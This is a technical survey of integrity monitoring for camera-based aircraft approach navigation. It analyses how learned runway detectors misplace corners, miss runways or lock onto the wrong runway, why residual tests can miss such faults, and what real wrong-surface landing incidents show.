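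Whether an error counts as a fault also depends on the true corner position, which is unknown in flight. The residual test is the nearest substitute, but it is weak with only four corners. They give eight measurements for six unknowns, so the fitted pose absorbs, on average, three quarters of the squared error in a single coordinate. If that error is 8 standard deviations, its square is 64, of which about 16 remains in the residual. Ordinary noise adds about 2, for a total of about 18. At the false-alarm rate in the simulation by Bruvik and colleagues, the test rejects an image only above 23, so the misplaced corner could well pass.

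The remaining option is to say that a fault occurs when the image lies outside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the system may be used. Dario and colleagues write a domain for runway detection that requires clear daylight and no adverse weather, such as fog or rain, but does not mention haze. If light haze is outside the domain, the aircraft should not be using the camera, and the problem is to notice the haze. If light haze is inside the domain, this definition does not settle whether the error is a fault.

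Dario and colleagues therefore divide the images inside the domain further. Some are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the network may or may not cope with them. Others resemble the training data, but the network still fails on them, and engineers can rarely find out why. Each problem has its own kind of monitor. One checks the operating conditions, another compares the image with the training data, and a third examines the network's internal values or output for signs of failure.

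An integrity calculation naturally starts from the output definition, because a protection level is a claim about how errors are distributed, whatever their cause. But the calculation also depends on how often faults occur and how large they get, and estimating this usually requires identifying a cause. For example, weather records show how often an airport has haze, but there are no records of how often a detector makes 8-sigma errors.

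### Tracing an error from pixels to position

In *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, Zhu, Meurer and Günther avoid having to choose a single line by separating normal error from faults at each stage of the processing:

- **Pixel intensity.** Thermal noise in the sensor and slight lens blur are normal. Overexposure and motion blur are faults.
- **Feature location.** Noise in the pixels becomes scatter in the position of a corner, and imperfect camera calibration adds a small constant bias. A large bias is a fault.
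- **Association.** The software pairs each point in the image with a surveyed point on the ground. A pairing is either right or wrong, so this stage has no normal error.
- **Pose.** Errors from the earlier stages carry through, and the solver can add its own by settling on a wrong solution.

Haze reduces contrast in the image, which causes the detector to misplace a corner. The corner is still paired correctly, but its displacement makes the computed pose wrong.

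This separation is useful because some faults are obvious at one stage and nearly invisible at the next. When part of an image is overexposed, the edge of the white area can look like the edge of an object. Zhu, Meurer and Günther show this with a treetop against a bright sky. After they brighten the image, the software still finds corners there, but they have moved together. A check on the corner positions may miss this, while a simple check on the overall brightness would catch it. Motion blur can also produce a second set of corners, all shifted by about the same amount.

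Satellite navigation treats a fault as a bias added to some of the measurements, but wrong pairings need a different mathematical description. Four corners have 16 combinations of faulty and sound corners. There are also 24 ways to pair four image points with four surveyed points, and 23 of them are wrong even if the network has located every corner perfectly.

The framework covers only methods that locate features. It leaves out end-to-end networks, which output a pose directly from an image and have no intermediate corners or pairings for a monitor to check. Such a network can express its confidence as a distribution, but the survey found no tool that could guarantee the integrity of that output or of the resulting position. Zhu, Meurer and Günther also exclude methods that compare raw brightness from one image to the next, because those assume the lighting stays constant.

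A network that finds corners and passes them to a geometric solver fits the framework but solves only part of the problem, because the step from pixels to corners is as hard to inspect as it would be in an end-to-end network. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) took a stricter view when designing a landing system for air taxis. In *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility*, García Crespillo, Zhu and colleagues (2023) require processing that people can interpret, robustness to changes in light, and redundant measurements. They chose an algorithm that locates feature points on surveyed markers, which an operator can paint on the landing site fairly cheaply. They also warn that the frequency and size of vision faults depend heavily on the scene, the sensors and the algorithm, so fault figures for one system may not apply to another.

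### What changes when the detector is a network

A network can make large errors even when nothing has malfunctioned. It performs the same calculation on every image, so the same image always gives the same error, and an 8-pixel error in haze may simply be a result of its training. Conventional corner detectors also make repeatable errors. Zhu, Meurer and Günther ran one on a picture of a chessboard and found visible errors at about half of the detected corners. These errors, which they describe as bias rather than noise, hardly changed when they repeated the detection. Averaging over successive images would not remove such a bias if the scene changes slowly, as it does on approach. Thys and colleagues assume that a vision fault lasts for the whole approach.

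The size of the error also depends on the scene. In a single picture of the chessboard, the corners in shadow, those in good light and the one nearest the lamp had different error distributions. Zhu, Meurer and Günther conclude that using one distribution for the whole image is inappropriate. This is a good argument for predicting a standard deviation for each corner, as the network of Valentin and colleagues does.

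But that standard deviation is itself learned. Valentin and colleagues compared the predicted uncertainties with the actual errors on a validation set and found a close match, with typical standard deviations of about 1 pixel. The network was slightly overconfident, and they suggest raising each value by about 20% for safety-critical use. The set's 1,261 images give about 10,000 coordinate errors, enough to check the distribution out to roughly four standard deviations. The nominal part of a Category I protection level relies on the distribution beyond five standard deviations, where the errors are only assumed to be normally distributed.

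Valentin and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that many independent sources of error, such as camera noise and variations in lighting, add up to something close to a normal distribution. Haze doesn't fit this argument well, because it is a single cause that can blur every edge in the image.

An error in the learned standard deviation also moves the line between normal error and fault. If the standard deviation is too small, ordinary errors look like faults and the monitor raises too many alarms, while the nominal part of the protection level comes out too small. If the standard deviation is too large, real faults look ordinary and the residual test misses more of them. Retraining the network can therefore change which errors count as faults, even if the runway, camera and weather stay the same.

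### Two classifications and their budgets

Two publications from 2026 classify overexposure and motion blur differently. Zhu, Meurer and Günther treat both as faults. Thys and colleagues treat them as nominal noise, along with atmospheric disturbances and runway reflections, and count even an extremely large error of this kind as rare normal performance. They recognise only two faults in what the camera observes: a landmark that does not belong to the intended runway, and a landmark paired with the wrong coordinates.

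Bruvik and colleagues instead define a fault by output, as any structural departure from the network's predicted normal distribution. For example, the network might mistake something else for a corner or a runway edge. They also name lighting artefacts as one way a model can fail.

Applied to five events, the two definitions give these results:

| Event | Thys and colleagues | Bruvik and colleagues |
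|---|---|---|
| Haze scatters the corners more, and the predicted σ grows to match | Nominal | Nominal |
| Haze moves one corner by 8σ | Nominal, in the extreme tail | Fault |
| A corner belongs to another runway | Fault | Fault |
| The software swaps two corners | Fault | Fault |
| A lens defect shifts all four corners | Equipment failure, with its own budget | Fault in four corners, more than a four-corner system can monitor |

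To separate out equipment failures, Thys and colleagues assume that a measurement is correct, apart from environmental effects, if neither the sensor nor the processing has failed. A learned detector undermines this assumption because it can misplace a corner without any failure. Their list of processing failures includes errors in feature detection, so a designer could assign the 8-pixel error to the manufacturer's budget. But the navigation system's monitor does not check for failures in that budget.

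The two classifications also divide the total integrity risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach differently. Thys and colleagues allot 4 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth of the total, to nominal error and the rest to vision faults, a split they call arbitrary. (The article prints the fault share as 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, but the two shares add up to the total only if it is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.) Bruvik and colleagues divide their risk budget equally because no fault statistics exist for corner predictions.

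To illustrate what moves from one budget to the other, suppose that haze causes an error of 8 pixels or more in one out of 10,000 corner measurements.

If the designer counts these errors as nominal, the normal distribution needs a standard deviation of at least 2.1 pixels instead of 1 to include them. Bruvik and colleagues show that protection levels grow in proportion to the pixel noise, so the levels would roughly double. At 2 km, with orientation from another sensor, the vertical protection level would rise from about 6 m to more than 12 m, which is above the strict end of the Category I vertical alert limit. Protection levels would be this large on clear days too, unless the network increases its standard deviation only when there is haze.

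If the designer counts these errors as faults, the standard deviation can stay at 1 pixel. But they would use up the entire fault probability of 1 in 10,000 that Bruvik and colleagues assume for each corner, leaving nothing for misidentified corners. Haze is also likely to disturb several corners at once, but their four-corner calculation covers a fault in only one.

Either choice can be consistent, but it is dangerous to combine the convenient part of each, a standard deviation measured on clear images and a fault list that contains only wrong landmarks and wrong pairings. The 8-pixel error is then too large for the nominal model and missing from the fault list, so neither budget covers it.

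### How engineers write an operational design domain for approach

Both classifications depend on defining where the system will operate, because a standard deviation for normal error means little unless we know which weather and runways count as normal. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the operational design domain of an AI component as the conditions in which it is designed to work as intended, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance on how to specify this domain, and proposes a standard table format.

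In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work through this process for a vision-based landing system. They begin with the geometry of a landing because a full list of relevant conditions could be endless. Six parameters, three for position and three for orientation, define what they call a generic landing approach cone, an idea from *LARD* (2023), which introduced a public set of runway images.

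Cappi and colleagues then narrow the domain to suit the detector. The runway must have the standard pattern of stripes at its threshold and be fully visible, and the aircraft must be inside the cone of only one runway. They add this last condition because an object detector on its own can hardly tell which of two parallel runways is the right one. The designers of the whole system must review these restrictions and may not accept them. Finally, Cappi and colleagues translate the conditions into properties of the image. For instance, a range of weather becomes a range of contrast and brightness.

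The latest version of the image set comes with a revised domain. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, include airports with several runways, because airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. They also let the permitted angles vary with distance:

| Limit | Cappi and colleagues | *LARD 2.0* | Possible check in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.15 to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 0.28 to 6 km from the threshold | Position and runway database |
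| Sideways angle | ±4° | ±3° | Position and runway database |
| Descent path angle | 2.2 to 3.8° | 1.8 to 5.2° | Position and runway database |
| Pitch | −8 to 0° | −15 to +5° | Inertial unit |
| Roll | ±10° | ±30° beyond 4.5 km, ±15° down to 2.5 km, then ±10° | Inertial unit |
| Heading relative to runway | ±10° | ±24° beyond 2.5 km, then ±18.5° | Inertial unit and runway database |
| Markings | Threshold stripes | Threshold stripes | Database, if it is up to date |
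| Runway fully visible | Required | Not listed | Partly, from position; an obstruction appears only in the image |
| Weather and light | Clear daylight, no fog or rain (as Dario and colleagues write it) | Optimal weather | Clock for time of day; no direct measurement of haze or glare |

The limits can conflict. Cappi and colleagues measure distance from the aiming point, which is 300 m beyond the threshold. Taken literally, their inner limit of 0.15 km puts the aircraft over the runway with the near corners behind it, but their domain also requires the whole runway to be visible. *LARD 2.0* measures from the threshold and stops 280 m short of it. Its outer limit of 6 km covers less than half of the final approach segment.

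Images for training and testing also have to match the domain, but some don't. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the original set, about 64%, were inside the approach cone. Bougacha and colleagues created images of the same scenes with several mapping services and flight simulators. These sources place runways in slightly different positions, so a camera position near the edge of the cone can be inside it in one source and outside it in another. The team labels such cases separately, as an "Extended ODD" with tolerance margins.

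### What the aircraft can check

Dario and colleagues built a monitor for the cone. They assume that a satellite receiver supplies the position and an inertial unit the orientation, and the monitor compares both with the limits. Because it applies fixed rules to measured numbers, engineers can verify and certify it much as they would other avionics.

Position accuracy matters here because the cone is narrow close to the runway. On a 3° descent, an aircraft reaches the Category I decision height about 840 m before the threshold, where the *LARD 2.0* cone extends only 44 m to either side of the centre line. Category I tolerates a sideways error of up to 40 m, and a monitor with that error could accept an aircraft well outside the cone.

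The monitor needs an independent position, but in the design by Thys and colleagues, the camera takes over only once the satellite service that provides that position has failed. The barometric altimeter still gives a height, and the inertial unit can carry the last good position forward for a while, with a growing error. Beyond that, the aircraft would have to use the camera's position estimate to check whether it may use the camera.

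Weather and light are harder still to define precisely. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of a simulated automatic landing, sets numerical limits, with an ambient light intensity between 0.2 and 1.2 and a light source at an angle between −0.1 and 0.6 radians (about −6° to 34°) to the runway. These settings define the simulated environment exactly, but an aircraft would need some way to measure the equivalent quantities outside. The domains in the table do not give a minimum visibility in metres. Airports publish weather reports only every half hour or hour, as García Crespillo and colleagues mention when discussing air pressure, and a precision approach lasts about 150 seconds.

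Dario and colleagues could not check the weather limit in their own domain because the image set has no data on weather or lighting. To test their other monitors, they added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to 2,212 test images. The recorded position and orientation stayed the same, so the monitor for the cone could not detect these changes.

A second monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four values is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, for example in the outermost 1%. This compares the image with the training set, which may not match the written domain. The monitor could reject a harmless image with unusual colours and accept a slightly hazy one that has ordinary values but in which the detector misplaces one corner by 8 pixels.

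## Missed, false and misplaced runway detections

Whatever the cause, the detector can make three kinds of error. It can miss a runway that is in view, report a runway where there is only a road, or find the right runway but misplace one or more of its corners.

### What the filter receives

When the detector misses the runway, the navigation filter gets no measurement from that image. It relies on the inertial unit and the altimeter, and its stated uncertainty grows. If that uncertainty grows at least as fast as the real error, the protection level eventually exceeds the alert limit and the system becomes unavailable, so misses reduce continuity. One missed image matters little, since the networks of Valentin and colleagues process 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop, but a gap of many seconds can end the approach.

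Misses are probably most common far out, where the runway covers few pixels. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels wide, with a 60° field of view in a sample configuration. At 6 km, a runway 45 m wide and 3 km long would be about 7 pixels wide at its near end and 16 pixels tall. At 280 m, the near end would be about 140 pixels wide. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) gives 14 pixels as the smallest size at which its detector of other aircraft is reliable, with a 95% probability of tracking them. The runway's near end reaches that width at about 2.9 km, but the comparison is loose because a runway is a different target and its length also helps the detector.

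A false detection gives the filter a complete measurement of four corners with standard deviations, and the software pairs them with the surveyed corners of a runway that is somewhere else. The filter has no direct sign of the error, so the harm is to integrity. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020) named mistaking a freeway for a runway as the critical error on a vision-guided approach. It called for few false detections at that stage and few misses later, when the task becomes finding obstacles on the runway. Distance probably matters too. Far out, the image includes more roads and the runway is small. Closer in, the runway is easier to recognise, but the crew has less time to correct a false position.

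Raising the confidence score that a candidate must reach reduces false detections but increases misses. Dario and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.695 because it gave the best compromise on a standard measure. That measure weights both errors equally, which an integrity budget would not.

With a misplaced corner, the filter receives a measurement of the right runway in which some coordinates are wrong. This harms integrity if the system accepts the measurement and continuity if it rejects it. The same pixel error does more damage at long range. Sideways error grows in proportion to distance, and the error in a distance calculated from the runway's width grows with its square. For the camera and 50 m runway that Bruvik and colleagues simulate, one pixel corresponds to:

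| Distance to the runway | Sideways error | Error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 82 cm | 98 m |
| 2 km | 27 cm | 11 m |
| 1 km | 14 cm | 3 m |

Large misplacements may be more common than a normal distribution predicts, partly because of how engineers train these detectors. Klushyn and colleagues explain that a widely used training penalty levels off for large errors, so training does little to correct a corner that is far from its true position. On a public set of everyday images, a distribution with heavier tails than the normal fit the errors best. Hidden or cut-off points and inaccurate labels also produce large errors.

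### What two spare measurements can reveal

In units of each coordinate's standard deviation, the residual left after fitting a pose to the four corners is

$$r = (I - HH^{\dagger})(v + f)$$

where v is ordinary noise, f is the fault, and H describes how each pixel coordinate changes when the pose changes. The matrix HH† picks out the part of the error that a change of pose can explain. The fit absorbs that part, which becomes position or orientation error, and r contains the rest.

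With four corners, r has only two dimensions, one for each spare measurement. If only normally distributed noise is present, the probability that its squared length exceeds a threshold T is

$$P(\|r\|^2 > T) = e^{-T/2}$$

A threshold of 23 therefore gives one false alarm in 100,000 images.

The two spare measurements can show whether the four points could be the image of a rectangle, and whether that rectangle has the runway's ratio of length to width. They cannot confirm its size, because a smaller rectangle with the same proportions gives the same image at a shorter distance. For example, a 900 m stretch of straight road 15 m wide has the same proportions as a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide. If the detector marked off that stretch as the runway, an aircraft 100 m above the road would obtain a height of about 333 m with a residual of zero. The residual test would not detect this error, but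 a comparison with the altimeter or the previous position could.

One misplaced corner adds an error in two coordinates, which normally changes the two-dimensional residual, though the change may be small. The fit absorbs most of the squared error, so with the threshold above, a corner must be wrong by about 14 standard deviations before the test catches it 99 times in 100. At 2 km, with a standard deviation of one pixel, an outward error of that size in a near corner makes a distance calculated from the runway's width about 140 m too short.

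The test also cannot identify the faulty corner, because when any one corner is left out, the other three provide six measurements for six unknowns and generally fit exactly. The system therefore has to discard the whole image, which turns a misplaced detection into a missed one. A fifth keypoint would allow the system to identify the faulty one. Klushyn and colleagues propose dropping corners with high uncertainty before the fit, but dropping even one of four corners leaves no redundant measurements for the test.

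Errors in two corners can leave no residual. Some changes of pose move only the two far corners in the image, so if the detector misplaces those corners in the same way, the fit matches all four perfectly with the wrong pose. The same applies to any combination of errors in the four corners that looks like a change of pose.

### The experiment of Valentin and colleagues

Valentin and colleagues built a network that supplies the uncertainties this test needs, then tried the test on its output. They used 10,093 images from the original *LARD* set for training and 1,261 for validation. The images measure about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and the runway often fills only a small part of them, so they cropped each image to a square of 224 by 224 pixels around the runway. If the runway was too large for the square, they first halved the image's resolution until the runway fit.

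They attached their weighted-average stage for locating corners to three standard image networks. For comparison, they also trained each network with a conventional final stage that computes the coordinates directly. The mean errors, in pixels, were:

| Image network | Conventional final stage | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

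These errors are measured in pixels of the reduced image. If a runway is 800 pixels across in the original, the software halves the resolution twice, so an error of 0.8 pixels corresponds to 3.2 pixels on the camera's sensor. Reducing the image therefore loses some of the accuracy that an aircraft gains by flying closer.

The team checked the uncertainties using the smallest network, ResNet18, and found them slightly overconfident, which raises the test's false alarm rate. If real errors are 20% larger than predicted, the squared residual is 44% larger, and a threshold set for one false alarm in 100,000 images gives about one in 3,000. Increasing each standard deviation by about 20%, as the researchers suggest, would restore the intended rate.

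The test is an adaptation of Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM), in which a satellite receiver checks whether its measured ranges agree. On the validation images, the residuals closely followed the theoretical distribution for normal errors. The researchers then simulated a fault they describe as common, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 m too close. They simulated it by keeping the network's predictions and shifting the reference points in the calculation by 184 m. The residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones.

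This is good evidence that the test can catch a large error in the runway's apparent length, one of the two properties it checks. The experiment covers only this fault, so there are no results for smaller shifts, a single misplaced corner or a road mistaken for a runway. The paper also doesn't report a rate of missed faults. The way the researchers prepared the images also removes some difficulties. Each crop contains the whole runway, as if the detection stage never failed. They chose the validation images at random, so the same runways may appear in training and validation. Dario and colleagues split their own training data by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike.

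Valentin and colleagues also state that the test performs worse as the errors of the different corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect the fault at all if they are perfectly correlated. For example, if all four corners move 10 pixels to the right in the camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulate, the shift looks almost exactly like a 0.08° turn of the camera, so the fit changes the estimated heading and leaves almost no residual.

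An independent source of orientation would help, because only position would have to be estimated and five measurements would be spare instead of two. At 2 km from a 3 km runway, the 10-pixel shift would then leave a squared residual of about 62, above the threshold of about 31 for the same false-alarm rate. But an error of 0.08° in the supplied heading would produce the same residual, so the inertial unit's heading would have to be more accurate than that.

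### Measured rates of missed and false detections

Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure how well detectors find runways, but none breaks down its results by distance or by the runway's apparent size.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors on the original *LARD* images. The other three studies are *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, one by Dario and colleagues, and one by Bougacha and colleagues.

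| Benchmark | Test images | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zouzou and colleagues | Synthetic and real | Average precision 97 to 98% | Several labelled runways in one image |
| Dario and colleagues | 2,212 synthetic, 79 runways | Found 78% of runways; 87% of reported boxes were correct | Real images, several labelled runways in one image |
| Bougacha and colleagues | Synthetic, from half of 260 airports | Average precision 97% | Night, bad weather, corner positions |
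| *Keyline Detection with YOLO* | 683 real, 10 airports | At least three usable corners in 71% of images | Error in aircraft position |

Average precision combines misses and false detections over all confidence thresholds. It is useful for comparing detectors, but an integrity calculation needs the rate of each error at the threshold the aircraft uses.

Detection scores also depend on how closely a reported box must match the true one. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Bougacha and colleagues obtained 97% when they required an overlap of at least 50%, but only 81% when they required 75%. Dario and colleagues required 70%. Under such a rule, a box on the correct runway that overlaps too little counts as both a false detection and a miss, so the published figures do not separate missed, false and misplaced detections.

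A strict overlap rule is hardest to meet for small, distant runways. A sideways shift of one pixel cuts the overlap to 75% for a box 7 pixels wide, but only to about 99% for a box 140 pixels wide. Some of the drop from 97% to 81% may therefore come from distant runways whose boxes are only a pixel or so off. Bougacha and colleagues leave a breakdown by distance and size to future work.

A box with high overlap can still miss some of the runway's corners. When Zouzou and colleagues also required the box to enclose the whole runway, the scores fell from 97 and 98% to about 1%. The next stage looks for corners only inside the box, and the researchers consider a pose unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. To enclose the whole runway at least 70% of the time, they enlarged the boxes by margins measured on separate images, averaging 7 to 12 pixels per side. The enlarged boxes enclosed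 it in 74 to 77% of cases. The 70% rate is guaranteed only if new images resemble those used to set the margins.

In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, only 77.7% of the real test images contain three or more visible runway corners. The detector found at least three usable corners in 71.3% of the images, which is close to the best that corners alone allow. Adding the runway's edges and centre line raised the share of images with at least three usable features to 99.3%. The criterion for "usable" is generous, though, since a corner can be 8 pixels off and still count if the runway's box measures 200 by 200 pixels.

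The images run from 6 km before the threshold to 1 km beyond it, where the near corners are behind the aircraft. With a level camera like the one in Bruvik and colleagues' simulation, the near corners stay in the frame until about 100 m before the threshold, well after the aircraft has passed the Category I decision height. Missing corners may therefore be a bigger problem for automatic landing than for a Category I approach, but the pooled figure isn't enough to confirm this.

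Dario and colleagues also measured how many errors their monitors removed. The detector was wrong on about 20% of the images. Together, the monitors for operating conditions, image statistics and the network's internal values rejected about half of those errors, but they also rejected many correct results. They discarded 41% of all images, and about 18% of the remaining ones still contained an error. The monitor of image statistics did no better than chance on these images, rejecting 19% of them and catching 20% of the errors. The monitor of internal values caught about the same share of errors while rejecting only 11% of the images.

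A simulator could supply the missing breakdown by distance. *PASS* (2026) describes a simulator that generates images along a known flight path and calculates where each runway corner should appear, without relying on a detector. Researchers can then compare the detected corners with the true ones throughout an approach, including when simulated birds hide part of the runway.

### Faults that last from one image to the next

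These benchmarks judge each image separately, but an aircraft's camera produces a sequence. A tracker can use the last position and the aircraft's motion to predict where the runway should appear, and reject detections far from that prediction. It can also require several detections before accepting an object. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a confirmation step of this kind that counts a runway-sign detector's hits and misses over successive detections.

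Suppose a detector reports a road as a runway in 1% of images, and the system accepts a runway only if it appears in at least three of five images. If the errors are independent, the probability of accepting the road in a given set of five falls to about 1 in 100,000. If an error in one image always recurs in the other four, the probability stays at 1 in 100.

Independence between images is plausible for some faults, such as a random hardware error that corrupts one calculation, but much less so for errors that come from the scene. At 70 m/s and 30 images per second, an aircraft moves about 2.3 m between images. At a distance of 2 km, the near end of a 50 m wide runway grows from 184 pixels to 184.2, so the network receives nearly the same picture and is likely to make nearly the same error.

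Tracking can strengthen a persistent fault. Suppose the detector mistakes a paint mark 5 m outside a near corner for the corner. The mark is fixed to the ground, so it moves through the image as a real corner would, and its motion gives the tracker no basis for rejecting it. The runway appears 10% too wide, which makes a distance calculated from its width about 9% too short. At 6 km the corner is only 6 pixels off, well below the roughly 14 pixels at which the residual test becomes reliable. The error reaches 14 pixels at about 2.6 km.

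After 48 seconds of flight, the filter has received more than 1,400 measurements with the same fault. A Kalman filter, the usual type, assumes that the noise in each measurement is independent. Averaging 1,400 independent measurements of a fixed quantity would reduce the uncertainty by a factor of about 37. Because these measurements share the same error, averaging doesn't remove it, but the filter's stated uncertainty still shrinks.

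Recovery can then be slow. If the detector finds the true corner again, its position disagrees with the filter's prediction, and a strict tracker may reject the correct measurement. If the residual test discards the images instead, the filter carries forward a position that is already wrong. Designers can make the filter allow for persistent errors, which enlarges the protection levels, or restart the tracker after repeated disagreements, which risks letting isolated false detections back in. To choose between these, they need to know how long detector faults usually last, which tests on single images cannot measure.

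## Locking onto the wrong runway

A detector can place all four corners exactly, and the aircraft can still receive a position that is wrong by hundreds of metres. This happens when the detector picks a neighbouring parallel runway, or a taxiway that looks like a runway, instead of the runway whose coordinates the software uses. The corners are still sharp, the network's uncertainties are small and the fitted pose matches every corner.

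The selection step allows this because it keeps the candidate with the highest score, which reflects how much an object looks like a runway, not which runway the controller assigned. When two runways are in view, both can be correct detections. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha and colleagues check every runway that could be in view and label it valid if the aircraft is inside its approach cone, which extends 3° to either side. An aircraft on the centre line of one runway is therefore also inside the cone of a parallel runway 229 m away until it is about 4.4 km from the threshold. Training on such images teaches the network to find both runways.

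### Why the corners still agree

The image of a runway depends only on its shape and on where the camera is relative to it. If the runway and the camera both move by the same amount, the image stays the same. As with the stretch of road mistaken for a runway, it also stays the same if the runway and all distances to the camera grow or shrink by the same factor:

$$\mathrm{proj}(s\,\xi_k + d \mid s\,p + d,\ R) = \mathrm{proj}(\xi_k \mid p,\ R)$$

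Let ξ_k be the true position of corner k of the runway shown in the image, p the true position of the camera and R its orientation. Suppose the software instead uses the coordinates sξ_k + d, the corners of a runway s times as large in another place. The solver then finds the position sp + d, and the residual is zero apart from ordinary noise. If the two runways also point in different directions, the solver rotates the estimated heading to compensate.

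Adding keypoints on the same runway does not help against a wrong-runway lock. Bruvik and colleagues show that a residual test can cover a fault only if the fault-free keypoints are enough to determine the pose, which takes at least three. After a wrong-runway lock, every keypoint is faulty, however many the system uses.

Pairing errors within a single runway are easier to catch. Of the 23 wrong ways to pair four corners, only three always fit perfectly, because a rectangle is symmetrical. One of these puts the aircraft beyond the far end of the runway, facing the other way, and the other two put it below the ground. Knowing the aircraft's rough heading and height is enough to rule out all three. The remaining 20 generally leave a large residual. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* warns that wrong pairings are hard to detect from appearance in scenes with repetitive patterns, and parallel runways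 are such a pattern.

### Two examples with zero residual

A controller assigns an aircraft the right-hand of two identical parallel runways, which are 229 m (750 ft) apart with their thresholds side by side. The aircraft is on the assigned runway's centre line, but the detector picks the left-hand runway. The software treats the detected runway as the assigned one, so it reports that the aircraft is 229 m too far right. If guidance follows this position, it steers the aircraft left until the reported error is zero and the aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway.

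The error is almost six times the horizontal alert limit of 40 m. It comes from the distance between the two runways, so it does not shrink as the aircraft gets closer, unlike the error from a misplaced corner. The protection level does not reflect the error, because the corners are just as accurate as they would be for the right runway.

The second example involves runways of different sizes. The runway in the image measures 60 m by 3,200 m, and the software has the coordinates of one that measures 45 m by 2,400 m. Both are about 53 times as long as they are wide, so the fit is perfect with s = 0.75:

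| | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to threshold | 4,000 m | 3,000 m |
| Height | 210 m | 157 m |
| Angle of descent | 3° | 3° |

The height is wrong by about 52 m, which exceeds even the loosest vertical alert limit of 35 m. The angle is still correct, so the aircraft appears to be on a normal descent path. If the runway sizes are reversed, the aircraft is lower than the system reports, which is worse near obstacles.

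Unlike the sideways shift in the first example, a scale error changes the speed calculated from the camera positions. At 70 m/s the aircraft flies 700 m in ten seconds, but the camera positions advance by only 525 m. An inertial unit that measures speed independently would reveal the 175 m difference. It would not reveal the sideways shift, which adds a constant 229 m to every position and leaves the speed unchanged.

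### What unequal shapes and staggered thresholds reveal

The residual test can detect the mistake only if the two runways differ in proportions, and even then it may need a close view. The table gives the noise-free squared residual for two cases, with the camera that Bruvik and colleagues simulate and an error of one pixel per coordinate. In one case, the software mistakes a 45 m by 3,000 m runway for one of 45 m by 2,400 m.

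The other case uses a real taxiway at Seattle. *Wrong Surface Landings* (Cardosi, 2019), a presentation for the US Department of Transportation, gives the taxiway's width as 180 ft (55 m), including the shoulders, and the adjacent runway's as 200 ft (61 m). The calculation assumes that both are 2,900 m long.

| Distance | Runway with the wrong length | Taxiway read as a runway |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 9 | 3 |
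| 2 km | 39 | 13 |
| 1 km | 106 | 34 |

The test rejects an image that scores above 23, so at 4 km it would probably accept both. The fit compensates for most of the 600 m difference in length by changing the estimated pitch by about half a degree, which makes the reported height about 37 m too great. An inertial unit that measures pitch accurately would reveal the error. The taxiway's score stays below 23 until the aircraft is about 1.4 km away.

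Fitting a single runway does not reveal staggered thresholds, where one runway begins further along than the other. If the wrong runway is identical but begins 300 m further away, the reported position is wrong by 300 m along the track as well as 229 m across it. On a 3° descent, the aircraft also appears about 16 m below its path. An independent position would reveal this error more easily, because the total is 377 m instead of 229 m.

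Stagger may also make the fault more likely, because the runway that begins nearer the aircraft looks larger and could get the higher score. FAASTeam's *Wrong Surface Landing Incidents* (2017), a safety notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), similarly warns pilots that the longer or wider of two offset runways can be more prominent.

### Pilots who chose the wrong surface

The best-documented case involved Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320 that approached San Francisco shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017. The controller had cleared it to land on runway 28R, but the crew lined up with the parallel taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off.

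The parallel runway 28L was closed that night. Its lights were off, and a flashing X about 6 m wide marked its threshold, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the incident (quoted in Fortune, 2017). Both pilots later said that they had mistaken the lit runway on their left, which was actually 28R, for 28L and thought they were lined up with 28R.

Several cues, including the taxiway's green centre-line lights and flashing yellow guard lights, contradicted the crew's belief that they were lined up with the runway. But the NTSB findings that Cardosi reproduces also list cues that supported that belief. The lights of the waiting aircraft formed a straight line, and the lights on 28R looked the way those on 28L would have looked if it had been open. The investigators concluded that the crew's expectation outweighed the evidence against it. Flight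 Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident* (2018) reports that the NTSB's chairman thought a catastrophe could very easily have followed.

The aircraft passed over the first airliner at 100 ft (30 m). Flight Safety Australia's *Flight missed taxiway touchdown by 59 feet* (2017) gives its lowest height as 59 ft (18 m), and it overflew a second airliner before climbing. The captain had started a go-around because "things were not adding up", and the first officer called for one at the same moment. The captain of the first waiting aircraft had also asked on the radio where the flight was going. After a wrong-runway lock, the residual test gives no comparable warning, because the detected corners are consistent with one another.

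Aircraft approached or landed on a wrong surface 1,641 times between October 2016 and December 2022, or about five times a week, according to FAA figures published by GAJSC, a joint safety committee of the US government and industry. General aviation, which excludes airlines, accounted for 83% of the cases. The committee states that pilots or controllers intervened every time before an aircraft landed on the wrong surface, but its categories include landings on wrong runways and taxiways. NATCA (2018), the US air traffic controllers' union, reports that parallel runways account for 75% of wrong-surface landings.

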